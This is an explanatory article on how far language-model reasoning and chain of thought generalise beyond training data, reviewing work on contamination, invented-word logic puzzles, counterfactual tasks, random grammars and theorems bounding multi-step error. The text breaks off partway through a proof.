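# Out-of-distribution reasoning in large language models: when chain of thought generalises and when it is brittle to style

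## What does it mean to reason outside the training data?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It learns from a very large body of text, then from smaller sets of exercises. Many models can solve problems in arithmetic, logic and programming, and they often do better when they write out the intermediate steps first. Out-of-distribution reasoning means solving problems that differ from the training examples. Researchers disagree about how far this ability extends, partly because they mean different things by "differ" and partly because few of them can inspect the examples.

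### How training works

Language models are first trained to predict text. Developers collect web pages, scientific papers, program code and other text, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. This formula has no term for truth or logic. A model trained only this way is called a base model.

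Further training usually follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts text, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request. People, or a model standing in for them, mark the better one, and training makes it more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates answers, a program checks them (for example, by comparing a final number with the known result), and training makes the answers that passed more probable.

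*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for a family of models whose training data anyone can download. Pretraining, the prediction stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material and on long documents, before fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. This order varies between models. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and one variant of Olmo 3 went straight from base model to reinforcement learning.

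A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Asked what twelve pencils cost at three for two euros, a model might write that twelve pencils make four groups of three and that four times two is eight, then answer "eight euros". The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including the steps it has already written. A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

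It is no longer safe to assume that base models have processed only ordinary prose and picked up worked reasoning later. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put chains of thought into the training data before any fine-tuning. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence went much further. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon* (2026) are synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote them. They include worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and some 502 million documents written to display one of 47 modes of reasoning, such as counterfactual or game-theoretic argument. Anyone who claims that a form of argument was new to a recent base model has to account for such material.

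### Unlike the training data in which respect?

Statisticians treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution, P, and the cases a system is later given as draws from a distribution, Q. The later cases are in distribution if P and Q are the same, and out of distribution (OOD) if they differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a medical model that moves from one hospital to another. For language models, it lists changes such as new laws, prompt styles, tools and users. It also notes that perfect behaviour on the cases P covers need not constrain behaviour on other cases.

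The training distribution P is harder to specify for text than for images from a hospital scanner. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that the definition of out-of-distribution is less clear-cut for language than elsewhere in machine learning, partly because nobody has a natural model of how language is distributed. Taken literally, "not in the training data" is also too easy to satisfy, since most long sentences are new as exact strings of words. The phrase is therefore informative only when we specify in what respect the text is new.

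Suppose a model was trained only on two separate kinds of one-step argument. The first applies a rule to a fact, which logicians call modus ponens, and is always about wumpuses, daxes, feps and zorps: "Every wumpus is a dax. Rex is a wumpus. So Rex is a dax." The second joins two facts: "Rex is a dax. Rex is blue. So Rex is a dax and blue." Here are five ways a problem can fall outside that training set.

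| Kind of shift | Altered problem | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shift | Every trout is a fish. Tom is a trout. So Tom is a fish. | The things and the words for them |
| Composition shift | Every wumpus is a dax. Rex is a wumpus. Rex is blue. So Rex is a dax and blue. | Two known steps in one argument |
| Rule shift | Every wumpus is a dax. Rex is not a dax. So Rex is not a wumpus. | The rule of inference |
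| Length shift | Every wumpus is a dax. Every dax is a fep. Every fep is a zorp. Rex is a wumpus. So Rex is a zorp. | The number of steps |
| Style shift | rex is a wumpus btw, and all wumpuses are daxes, so he's a dax | The wording and layout |

For this imaginary model, trout are the unfamiliar subject. Whether a problem is novel depends on the training set, so a problem that looks strange to a person may be routine for a model, or the reverse.

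In all five rows, the correct answer to any given problem stays the same. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), who sorted 449 papers on how language systems generalise in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, write the distribution of problems x and answers y as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). In every row p(x) changes while p(y | x) does not, which is called covariate shift. The correct answer can also change, though this is mostly not a problem in deduction. In their example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

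The kinds overlap. The longer argument in the table could also be classed as a composition of one step with itself. *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (Saparov, Pang and colleagues, 2023) divides length further into depth (how many steps follow one another) and width (how many premises each step needs). Natural problems also tend to differ from the training data in several ways at once. A proof from an unfamiliar field has new terms, probably more steps and a different layout, so if a model fails on it, we can't tell which of these caused the failure.

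Whether an input is outside the training data also depends on the training stage. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format. Pretraining may have covered such formats while fine-tuning did not, in which case the model fails to follow the instruction even though it has the knowledge. The K2 Team wanted to reuse tens of millions of conversations as pretraining text, but a single chat template (the fixed text and markers around a user's message) would have become one of the most repeated patterns in the data. They therefore drew each conversation's layout from 21 sets of speaker labels and eight other arrangements, including a screenplay and an interview. An odd layout would be a smaller style shift for those models than for a model trained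 with one template throughout.

### New to the prompt, or new to the model

A prompt often contains demonstrations, which are worked examples placed before the question. Demonstrations don't change the model's weights. Researchers use "OOD" both for problems that differ from the demonstrations and for problems that differ from the training data. Saying that a model can solve the second kind is a much stronger claim.

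Saparov and colleagues explicitly define OOD as "out-of-demonstration". They gave each model eight sample proofs and then asked for a different kind of proof, such as a proof by contradiction after demonstrations of other rules. Proof by contradiction is standard in textbooks, so the models had very probably seen it in pretraining. The experiment therefore measures how far a model can generalise beyond the eight examples in its prompt.

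The "OOD" test in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) is easier to misread. The prompt contains corrections collected on 10×10 mazes, and the test uses 15×15 mazes. With corrections from 120 examples, the success rate was 57% on the small mazes and 49% on the large ones, compared with 16% and 9% without corrections. This is decent evidence that the corrections carry over to bigger mazes, but it doesn't show whether the model's training data included 15×15 mazes.

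A problem can also match the prompt but differ from the training data. If a prompt gives eight demonstrations in a language invented yesterday, a ninth sentence in that language matches them but probably resembles little in the training data. Demonstrations also don't act like a small training set. Saparov and colleagues found numerous cases where demonstrations of the same kind as the test problem gave worse results than demonstrations of a different kind.

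### How to establish that something was absent from training

Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that their test problems are new to the model. Sometimes the researchers had the training data but did not analyse it. Often they had no access to it, as is still normal with commercial models.

The easiest remedy is to invent words. Saparov and colleagues wrote "wumpus" where an ordinary example would have "cat", so that a model could not reach the right conclusion from what it knew about cats. (The next section discusses how models handle invented concepts.) This removes known facts, but the form of the argument is still familiar, since "every A is a B" appears in any logic primer. The words may not be new either. Hupkes and colleagues warn that nobody can tell whether a model has seen the test words before without access to its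 training data. Saparov and colleagues also published their puzzles and the code that generates them, so a model with more recent training data may well have seen many sentences containing "wumpus".

One way to test a model on problems it has not seen is to generate new ones. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses randomly generated chess positions with many pieces on the board. There are so many possible positions that the chance of a particular one appearing in the training data is negligible, though the paper acknowledges that it cannot formally guarantee this. The same holds for a freshly generated language, whose sentences are new even if its grammar is built from familiar parts. However, the model may have trained on the output of a similar generator. The K2 Team estimate that over 80% of the mathematics problems they collected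 for pretraining were procedurally generated, so a model may have trained on a very large number of problems similar to a newly generated one.

Researchers can also use problems published after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its data ends. These problems cannot be in the training data, provided that the developers state the date correctly and no later tuning stage used newer material. However, an examination question from this year can still repeat the idea of one from ten years ago. Comparing scores on old and new problems has a further weakness, because texts from different periods differ regardless of whether the model was trained on them. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, had to match the dates of their samples because drift over time makes methods for recognising training text look better than they are.

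Membership inference methods try to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set, typically from the probability the model assigns to the text. Shi and colleagues tested 18 of them on models with public training data, where they could check the answers. The best method averaged 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is far too weak to show that a particular puzzle was unseen.

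If the training data is open, one can search it for contamination, meaning test problems or close copies of them. Exact copies are easy to find. The K2 Team looked for matching runs of eight tokens and removed documents with enough overlap, but they state that this will not find a paraphrased or translated problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also counts solution fragments, discussions of a problem and synthetic text derived from it as contamination, since any of these can point towards the answer. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 test problems that were flagged only by a search allowing near matches, and manual checking found reworded versions of the same content among them.

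The most thorough search is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text for "semantic duplicates", training items that could teach a model to solve a test item, however they are worded. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for about 76% of their test set of CodeForces competition problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had run its own filters and has since corrected the error.

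A second experiment shows that a test problem can be absent from the training data in every wording and still become easier because the data includes versions of other problems from the same benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they had estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000, scores on the untouched half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Their further claim, that such gains mostly stay within one benchmark, is less well supported for MuSR. The model scored 28% on the comparison test, close to the 24% expected from random guessing, so the lack of improvement there is weak evidence.

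Open data is thus much better for proving that something is present than that it is absent. For stronger control, researchers train a model from scratch on text they have chosen themselves (discussed in a later section). *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote, and then puts typing errors into the test stories. The collection should contain essentially no typing errors, so they are new to the model, and the experimenters can set the exact percentage of altered words. However, such a model is tiny next to a commercial one, and its failures may not carry over.

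### Is the phrase too elastic?

Some people in online debates about language models object that "out of distribution" has stretched to cover whatever models cannot yet do. "Outside" makes sense only relative to some larger space, and the speaker chooses that space. Someone playing a new card game can fairly be described as facing either an unfamiliar game or a slightly new arrangement of familiar suits, turns and tricks. A critic can therefore wait for the result, then label every success "in distribution" and every failure "out of distribution", which makes the claim that models cannot reason out of distribution true by definition.

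Wang and colleagues count "capability" as a type of OOD, alongside unfamiliar subjects and formats, and give twenty-digit multiplication as an example. Any particular product of that size is surely rare in a training set, but it is on the list because models without a calculator tend to get it wrong.

The concept can also be stretched to the models' disadvantage. If a training item counts as a duplicate whenever learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, then a single textbook syllogism might count as a duplicate of the argument about Rex, and no problem with a familiar logical form would ever be new. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on the non-duplicate items most similar to MuSR problems, by a numerical measure, barely changed accuracy. Given that result, it would be wrong to dismiss a success by assuming that something vaguely similar was in the training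 data.

The objection is much weaker when researchers decide before the model answers how a problem must differ from the training data, and by how much, to count as outside it. The chess study used a threshold of 1,000 occurrences in a public database of games to decide which positions counted as familiar. Saparov and colleagues used a generator that sets the inference rules, depth and width of every proof. In both studies, a wrong answer cannot change which problems count as unfamiliar. However, each result covers only the kind of shift it tested, so success with invented words does not establish what happens when the proof gets longer or the wording changes.

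## Can a model reason about things it has never read about?

Since at least 2022, language models have been able to make deductions about subjects that researchers invented to test them. Most of the disagreement is about how to interpret this ability. An argument about an invented subject, such as wumpuses, still has a familiar form, and models have done much worse when researchers changed the rules of a task and not only the words.

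### Invented creatures and a single rule

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced the puzzle generator PrOntoQA. It makes up a hierarchy of three to ten kinds of thing in which, for example, every zumpus is a tumpus and every tumpus is a wumpus. Some kinds also get a property, such as being feisty. The generator then picks an individual, say Alex the zumpus, and moves one, three or five steps up the hierarchy to reach the statement the puzzle asks about. Every step uses modus ponens. The model gets eight solved puzzles, then has to write a proof for a new one and answer "true" or "false".

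The sentences come from a very simple grammar, so a program can turn each sentence of the model's chain of thought back into a logical formula and test whether the formula follows from the facts and the earlier steps. If it does, the step is valid. A valid step is still misleading if its premises belong to the correct proof but its conclusion does not, because it leads away from the goal.

The best model in the study was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned with human feedback. On five-step puzzles about invented kinds, about 93% of its steps were valid uses of modus ponens and about 6% were invalid. It did much worse on whole proofs, getting only 54.5% of the five-step ones right when the puzzle listed its facts in the reverse of the order the proof needs. None of the five smaller or older versions of GPT-3 did better than chance.

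Most failed proofs first went wrong at a misleading step. One puzzle asked whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. InstructGPT reasoned correctly as far as "Alex is a dumpus". It could then have settled the question with the fact that dumpuses are not hot, but it used the fact that dumpuses are vumpuses instead. One step later it reached the top of the hierarchy, with no facts left to apply, and made one up ("Numpuses are jompuses"), which put Alex back at the bottom. It then climbed the hierarchy again and finished with "Alex is feisty. True".

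Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 puzzles each. Sampling 40 chains of thought per puzzle and combining them gave 56% correct proofs, and using demonstrations that included wrong turns and recoveries gave 55%. Neither differs significantly from 54.5%. In the failed puzzles they inspected, the model had assigned the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so a more thorough search for the most probable proof wouldn't have helped.

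Other puzzles were about real animals, some with true facts and some with false ones such as "All mammals are cats". InstructGPT did much better with true facts than with invented words, and its accuracy did not drop between three steps and five. With false facts, it did slightly worse than with invented words. A good score on the puzzles with true facts therefore partly reflects what the model already knew about animals, and overstates how well it can deduce.

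Invented words don't remove every shortcut, though. In an early version of the puzzles, the property in the question appeared exactly once among the facts, with or without a "not". InstructGPT could use that alone to answer true or false almost perfectly, whatever the creatures were called. Saparov and He had to add a decoy sentence about an unrelated kind to remove this shortcut. I think this is the main reason to check the steps as well as the answers in experiments like this.

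### Rules that the demonstrations did not show

PrOntoQA uses one rule of inference. Its successor, PrOntoQA-OOD, uses six: modus ponens, joining two statements with "and", taking such a statement apart, weakening a statement with "or", proof by cases, and proof by contradiction. Saparov and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM and FLAN-T5, and Meta's LLaMA, with 100 trials for each rule. The eight demonstrations either all used the rule that the test problem needed or used only the other five rules.

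With matching demonstrations, most of the models could use every rule reasonably well, and GPT-3.5 did best. FLAN-T5, by far the smallest, managed only modus ponens and inferring A from "A and B". Size mattered less among the others. LLaMA did about as well as PaLM, which is eight times larger.

Without matching demonstrations, the models could still use both "and" rules, the "or" rule and, to some extent, modus ponens. They could not produce proofs by cases or by contradiction. GPT-3.5 was a partial exception, because it often reached the conclusion of a proof by contradiction through modus tollens instead (Rex is not a dax, every wumpus is a dax, so Rex is not a wumpus). The grading program accepted these proofs as valid.

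A proof by cases starts from a statement that at least one of several things is true, without telling us which. If each of them leads to the same conclusion, the conclusion holds. In symbols, from A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ A₃ and a proof of C from each Aᵢ, we may conclude C. One of the puzzles states that Max is a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus, and among its ten general facts are that all tumpuses, all rompuses and all lempuses are gorpuses. The task is to prove that Max is a gorpus. A correct proof goes as follows:

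1. Suppose Max is a tumpus. All tumpuses are gorpuses, so he would be a gorpus.
2. Suppose instead that he is a rompus. All rompuses are gorpuses, so again he would be a gorpus.
3. Suppose he is a lempus. All lempuses are gorpuses too, with the same result.
4. Max is at least one of the three, so he is a gorpus.

GPT-3.5, after demonstrations of the other five rules, wrote this:

| GPT-3.5's step | Is it valid? |
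|---|---|
| "Max is a tumpus or a rompus or a lempus." | Yes, the puzzle gives this |
| "Max is a tumpus." | No, the puzzle leaves open which of the three he is |
| "Tumpuses are wumpuses. Max is a wumpus." | It follows from the line above, but it is no help |
| "Rompuses are gorpuses. Max is a gorpus." | No, nothing has established that Max is a rompus |

The last line is exactly what the puzzle asked for, so anyone who looked only at the conclusion would mark this as correct.

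Both of the difficult rules require the writer to suppose something that may be false, draw consequences from it and then drop the supposition. Saparov and colleagues conclude that pretraining is not enough to teach models to do this, but that may be too strong. Most of the models produced reasonable proofs by cases after eight demonstrations, which seems very few for learning a rule of logic from nothing. It's at least as plausible that pretraining had taught the rule and the prompt failed to bring it out, particularly since the demonstrations of other rules may have steered the models towards direct proofs.

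The models did better at combining rules. Each demonstration used a single rule, while the test problem needed two, three or four kinds of rule in one proof. In all but three of the comparisons, accuracy was about the same as when the demonstrations also combined rules. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had difficulty with four kinds of rule. In one such puzzle, GPT-3.5 had to prove that Polly is not a lempus from several facts, including that certain things are not lorpuses. It miscopied "lorpus" as "lempus" and produced an incorrect one-step proof.

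Long proofs were mostly harder for the models Saparov and colleagues tested, however long the demonstrations were. When the models were given four demonstrations with proofs of depth two and tested on depths from two to five, accuracy fell as the proofs got longer. The paper's abstract describes this as difficulty in generalising to longer proofs, but accuracy also fell when the demonstrations were as long as the test proofs, with one exception for GPT-3.5 on a rule for "and".

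### Familiar tasks with one rule altered

A model has nothing to remember about wumpuses, so its memory can neither help nor interfere. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) set up the opposite situation by keeping the task familiar and changing a rule that everyone takes for granted. In decimal, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9, where 10 comes straight after 8, it is 100. A model that adds by a general procedure, carrying whenever a column reaches the base, should get both sums right, while one that relies on patterns specific to decimal should get only the first.

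"Reasoning or Reciting?" describes a task as a function f_w from problems to answers, where w stands for background conditions such as the number base. The paper introduces 11 tasks that change w, which ordinary tests hold fixed while varying the problem. It reports results for the 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2.

A model might answer wrongly only because it did not understand the altered rule, so each task has an easier comprehension check. For base 9, the model has to give the number that follows a given number, which shows whether it carries at the right point. The table shows GPT-4's scores in per cent when it was told to think step by step and given no worked examples.

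| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Score, usual | Score, altered | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a Python program returns | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Deduction | Premises fit common sense | Premises violate it | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving coordinates for three objects | Usual compass directions | Directions rotated by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
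| Judging whether a chess opening is legal (guessing gives 50) | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Numbers all alike or all different | Exactly two numbers alike | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

The work of Wu and colleagues was the main early evidence that models recite more than their scores suggest, and MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) brought it to a wider public. The coordinates task is the clearest case. GPT-4 could state the rotated directions without error, but it placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of problems. PaLM-2, generally the weaker model, scored 91% on the same problems. So a model can be better at the usual version of a task but worse at an altered one, although Wu and colleagues found that the models that did best on the usual version mostly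 did best on the altered one too.

When GPT-4 did arithmetic without being told to think step by step, it scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, which programmers use, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11. Similarity to base 10 cannot explain this, because bases 9 and 11 are the closest to it. Wu and colleagues think the likely reason is that bases 8 and 16 are more common in the training data.

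Asking GPT-4 to write out the steps raised its score to 39% in base 9, 57% in base 11 and 74% in base 16, but lowered it from 82% to 60% in base 8. The same instruction raised its score on the altered card game from 21% to 61%. One explanation Wu and colleagues offer for the cases where this lowers scores is that a model may have memorised the answers to particular inputs without learning how to derive them, so writing out a derivation adds errors.

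There is also evidence that GPT-4 does more than recite, and I think it deserves more weight than it usually gets. A single worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy on base-8 addition from 60% to 97%, and sixteen examples raised its accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained, since GPT-4 scored 99.9% in base 10 with the same number of examples. But a model that could only repeat decimal sums would not get 88% of base-9 sums right after sixteen examples. GPT-4 seems to have a general procedure for addition that it applied unreliably unless the prompt demonstrated it.

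Some of the altered tasks may simply be harder, since base 11 needs an extra digit and sums in base 9 have more digits on average. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that any of their altered rules might appear in the training data, so truly new rules might produce larger drops. People might not do much better at first either, though Wu and colleagues hypothesise that they would manage the altered versions if given enough time.

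The deduction task is the closest to PrOntoQA and has the smallest drop in the table. GPT-4 got 13 fewer of the 81 problems right when the premises violated common sense (for example, that corgis are reptiles). The models may have been able to swap the odd words back for sensible ones and solve the original problem. Still, the result agrees with what Saparov and He found for false facts about animals. Changing what an argument is about seems to hurt performance less than changing how a task works.

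### Grammars made up for the test

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues tested more recent models, including three reasoning models, on invented grammars. A context-free grammar is a list of replacement rules. Suppose the rules replace S with A B, A with C D, B with E F, and C, D, E and F with t43, t51, t66 and t72 respectively. Starting from S, this grammar generates only the string "t43 t51 t66 t72", so "t51 t43 t66 t72" is not in the language. The model gets a grammar and a string, with no demonstrations, and must decide whether the grammar generates the string.

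A program drew 200 such grammars at random. Each has up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two others, and the strings are 1 to 50 symbols long. Like the randomly generated chess positions, these grammars are very unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Researchers have also tested models by giving them a full description of a little-documented human language and asking for translations into it, but Petty and colleagues point out that such translations are hard to check and that nobody can set the difficulty of the language. Generating the grammars avoids both problems.

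Guessing would score 50% on this test. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 70.4%, gpt-4.1-mini 63.4% and the reasoning model o4-mini 59.2%. The other five models, which included gpt-4.1 and three small open models (one of them a reasoning model), scored between 48% and 54%. Most models did well on small grammars with short strings, but all fell to around chance on the largest grammars. This version of the test was fairly easy because the strings outside the language were random sequences of symbols rather than strings that almost belonged to it.

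In 2022, InstructGPT's main weakness was that it did not explore the alternatives when a proof could continue in several ways. On a small grammar, gpt-4.1-mini did explore alternatives. Given the string "t30 t24 t24 t23 t4", it listed the four places where the string could divide in two, looked for rules that would produce each part, and found a complete derivation. It had no demonstration to follow, and it had to ignore many of the grammar's rules.

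The ability did not hold up on harder problems. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the chains of thought of the three gpt-4.1 models into attempts at a derivation and guesses from surface features, such as the length of the string. As strings got longer, derivations gave way to guesses. In one case a model correctly rejected a string, on the grounds that it lacked a particular symbol. The grammar made no such demand and did not even contain the symbol, so the conclusion was right and the argument worthless, much as with GPT-3.5 and Max. OpenAI does not release the full chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini, so the evidence that they also began to guess is indirect: they wrote fewer tokens on the longer strings, where a sound method needs more. (A later section discusses length in detail.)

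Petty and colleagues fine-tuned two small models from Google's Gemma family on grammars, strings and correct answers, but accuracy did not improve significantly. This suggests that unfamiliarity with this kind of question was not the main obstacle, at least for small models. The training answers were only "yes" or "no", without derivations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could have learned the method from worked solutions.

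The paper appeared in July 2026, but the runs on OpenAI's models date from April and May 2025. It therefore shows what the reasoning models of that time could do, and the best models of late 2026 may well score higher. The older results call for even more caution. An earlier contest had found that larger models did worse at modus tollens, but this difficulty had gone by 2023, and GPT-3.5 used the rule correctly without any demonstration. The failures on proof by cases and base-9 addition come from 2023 models, and it would be a mistake to cite them as limits of current ones.

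### If the rule was familiar, what does success show?

Modus ponens is the rule that from f(a) and ∀x(f(x) → g(x)) we can conclude g(a), for any f, g and a. To apply it to wumpuses, a model has to put each word in the right place without having any information about it. Correctly filling the blanks in a pattern with arbitrary words is what it means to follow a formal rule, even if one can also call it pattern matching. People do the same thing when they apply the rule they learned at school to a new subject, and we would normally call that reasoning.

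Success with invented words supports this conclusion only if two conditions hold. The steps must be right as well as the answer, as the decoy sentence in PrOntoQA and the proof about Max show. The model must also choose between facts that fit the rule equally well. If the puzzle contains only one fact about dumpuses, a model can reach the goal with very little planning because there is only one path to follow. Saparov and colleagues added irrelevant facts to PrOntoQA-OOD for this reason.

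These experiments cannot show that a model can come up with a rule or method that its training data lacked. PrOntoQA applies standard logic to new creatures. The grammars in RELIC are new, but methods for parsing them have been in the literature for decades, and Petty and colleagues state that success on their test may only mean applying known solutions to new instances. The altered card game comes closest to an invented rule. GPT-4 had ten other cards to choose from and found the right one 61% of the time, far better than guessing but far below its perfect score under the usual rule. However, the prompt stated the altered rule, so the model only had to follow it. A later section considers new mathematics, which is a better test of whether models can find a method for themselves.

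It would help to know which training documents a particular piece of reasoning depends on, and the crudest way to find out is to count how often something appears in the training data. Razeghi and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found in 2022 that language models calculate significantly better with numbers that occur more often in their pretraining data. If models simply applied the rules of arithmetic, a number's frequency should make no difference. However, the result does not show that the models had stored the particular sums, because they could instead represent frequent numbers more accurately. In their own study, Wu and colleagues inferred, without counting, that bases 8 and 16 are more common in the training data.

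Adding documents to the training data and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence than counting. In the experiment described in the previous section, Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on versions of half the problems in a benchmark, and its scores on the other half also rose. The model cannot have learned the answers to the other half from those documents, because they did not contain those problems. It may have learned a general skill or a habit suited to that benchmark's stories, but the experiment was too weak to show which. So even when we can identify the documents that made an answer possible, we still don't know how general a procedure the model learned from them.

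## Why would writing out steps help with unfamiliar problems?

The main explanation for why writing out steps can help with an unfamiliar problem is that each step may be familiar even when the problem as a whole is new. The steps add no new information about the world, because the model produces them from the same weights and prompt it could have used to answer directly. Several groups have proved theorems that formalise this explanation. The theorems also identify the conditions needed for steps to help, and one shows how steps can make an answer worse.

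### Facts that never appear together

Most documents are about a few closely related things. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital but rarely describes its climate, while the page on Paris does. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" has split a question rarely answered in its training text into two that are often answered there.

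In general, suppose the training text shows A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. The model can still work out how likely C is given A by going through B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(B | A) · P(C | B), summed over every value B can take.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Some documents record that a river is high on 90% of mornings after rain in the hills and on 20% of other mornings. Other documents record that a warden closes the ford on 80% of mornings when the river is high and on 10% when it is low. No document mentions both the rain and the ford. After a wet night, the chance that the ford is closed is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. After a dry night, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. If half of all nights are wet and a model cannot connect the rain to the ford, its best estimate in both cases is the overall rate, 48.5%.

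The formula holds only if, once we know B, also knowing A doesn't change the probability of C. If the warden also closed the ford after every wet night, whatever the state of the river, the sum would be wrong.

When a language model reasons, it writes down one value of B, such as "the river is high", and predicts C from that instead of calculating the sum. A single chain of thought therefore gives a chance of either 80% or 10%, and only the average over many chains approaches 73%.

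Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers (about 33 million parameters) trained from scratch. They built ten random networks of 100 variables, each of which is 0 or 1 with a probability that depends on the variables linked to it. Each training sample was a short list of values, such as "X42=1", for variables close together in the network. For each network, the researchers picked 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and never included both members of a pair in the same sample. The models then had to estimate one member of a pair from the other.

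The models did this significantly better when they first wrote values for the intermediate variables than when they answered directly, with results averaged over ten attempts. Writing values for irrelevant variables gave no such benefit. Performance was almost the same whether the researchers or the models chose the intermediate variables. With only one or two attempts, however, writing steps was worse than answering directly, because a single guess at the intermediate values adds a lot of noise.

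Two control experiments show that the benefit depends on the training data. When each sample listed almost all the variables, writing out steps gave no substantial advantage. When each sample listed variables that were neighbours in some other network, the variables that appeared together mostly had little influence on each other, so the models had no reliable steps to chain and their estimates stayed close to the overall rate of the target variable. Models trained on local samples also gave almost perfect estimates without steps for strongly related pairs that had appeared together in training.

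The model that combined local data with written steps also needed less training data. It took about 200 million tokens to reach an accuracy that the direct-answering model reached only after about 650 million, even though the direct-answering model had seen the test pairs together during training.

Prystawski and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simple chain of variables in which the learner only sees neighbouring pairs. When asked directly about two distant variables, their idealised learner guesses uniformly. If it goes through the variables in between, its average estimate is λ times the truth plus (1 − λ) times the uniform guess, where λ is between 0 and 1. This multiplies the squared bias by (1 − λ)², so the steps always help, but they help less over longer chains because λ is a product with one factor for each link. If every factor is 0.9, about 4% of the original squared bias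 remains with two links and about 42% with ten.

This is good evidence that locally structured data is enough for steps to help, at least in a small world of linked facts. It's weaker evidence about current models, because recent base models have trained on millions of worked solutions and may have learned to reason in steps by imitating them.

### A bound on the error of many steps

The same idea applies to procedures. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, use the example of 7 × 26, which a model can calculate by working out 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. It could learn each step from one-digit products, multiplications by ten and additions, without training on a product like 7 × 26.

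Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove an upper limit on the error of such a model. They assume a pure form of composition shift, in which the training data contains examples of the individual steps but no complete solutions and no pairs of problem and final answer.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | The number of steps, of which the last is the final answer (4 for 7 × 26) |
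| k | The number of tokens the model writes in each step |
| zᵢ₋₁ | The state before step i, meaning all the text the model can use for that step |
| Rᵢ | The model's average loss on step i when everything written before it is correct |
| R | The model's average loss on the final answer when it works from its own earlier steps |
| B | The largest loss that a single token can have |

The loss on a token is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, capped at B. The loss on a step is the average over its k tokens. The theorem states that

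R ≤ (B · k / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T).

The proof looks at the first mistake:

1. Assume that the model always writes its most probable token. Until its first mistake, its text is identical to the correct solution. It therefore faces exactly the states for which Rᵢ gives its average loss.
2. When the model writes a wrong token, it must have given that token at least as much probability as the right one. The right token then had a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss was at least log 2, or about 0.69. Averaged over the k tokens of the step, the loss was at least (log 2)/k.
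3. A model with an average loss of Rᵢ on step i can therefore get that step wrong in at most a fraction k · Rᵢ / log 2 of cases.
4. Adding up these fractions limits the chance that any step goes wrong. Charging the maximum loss B whenever that happens gives the theorem.

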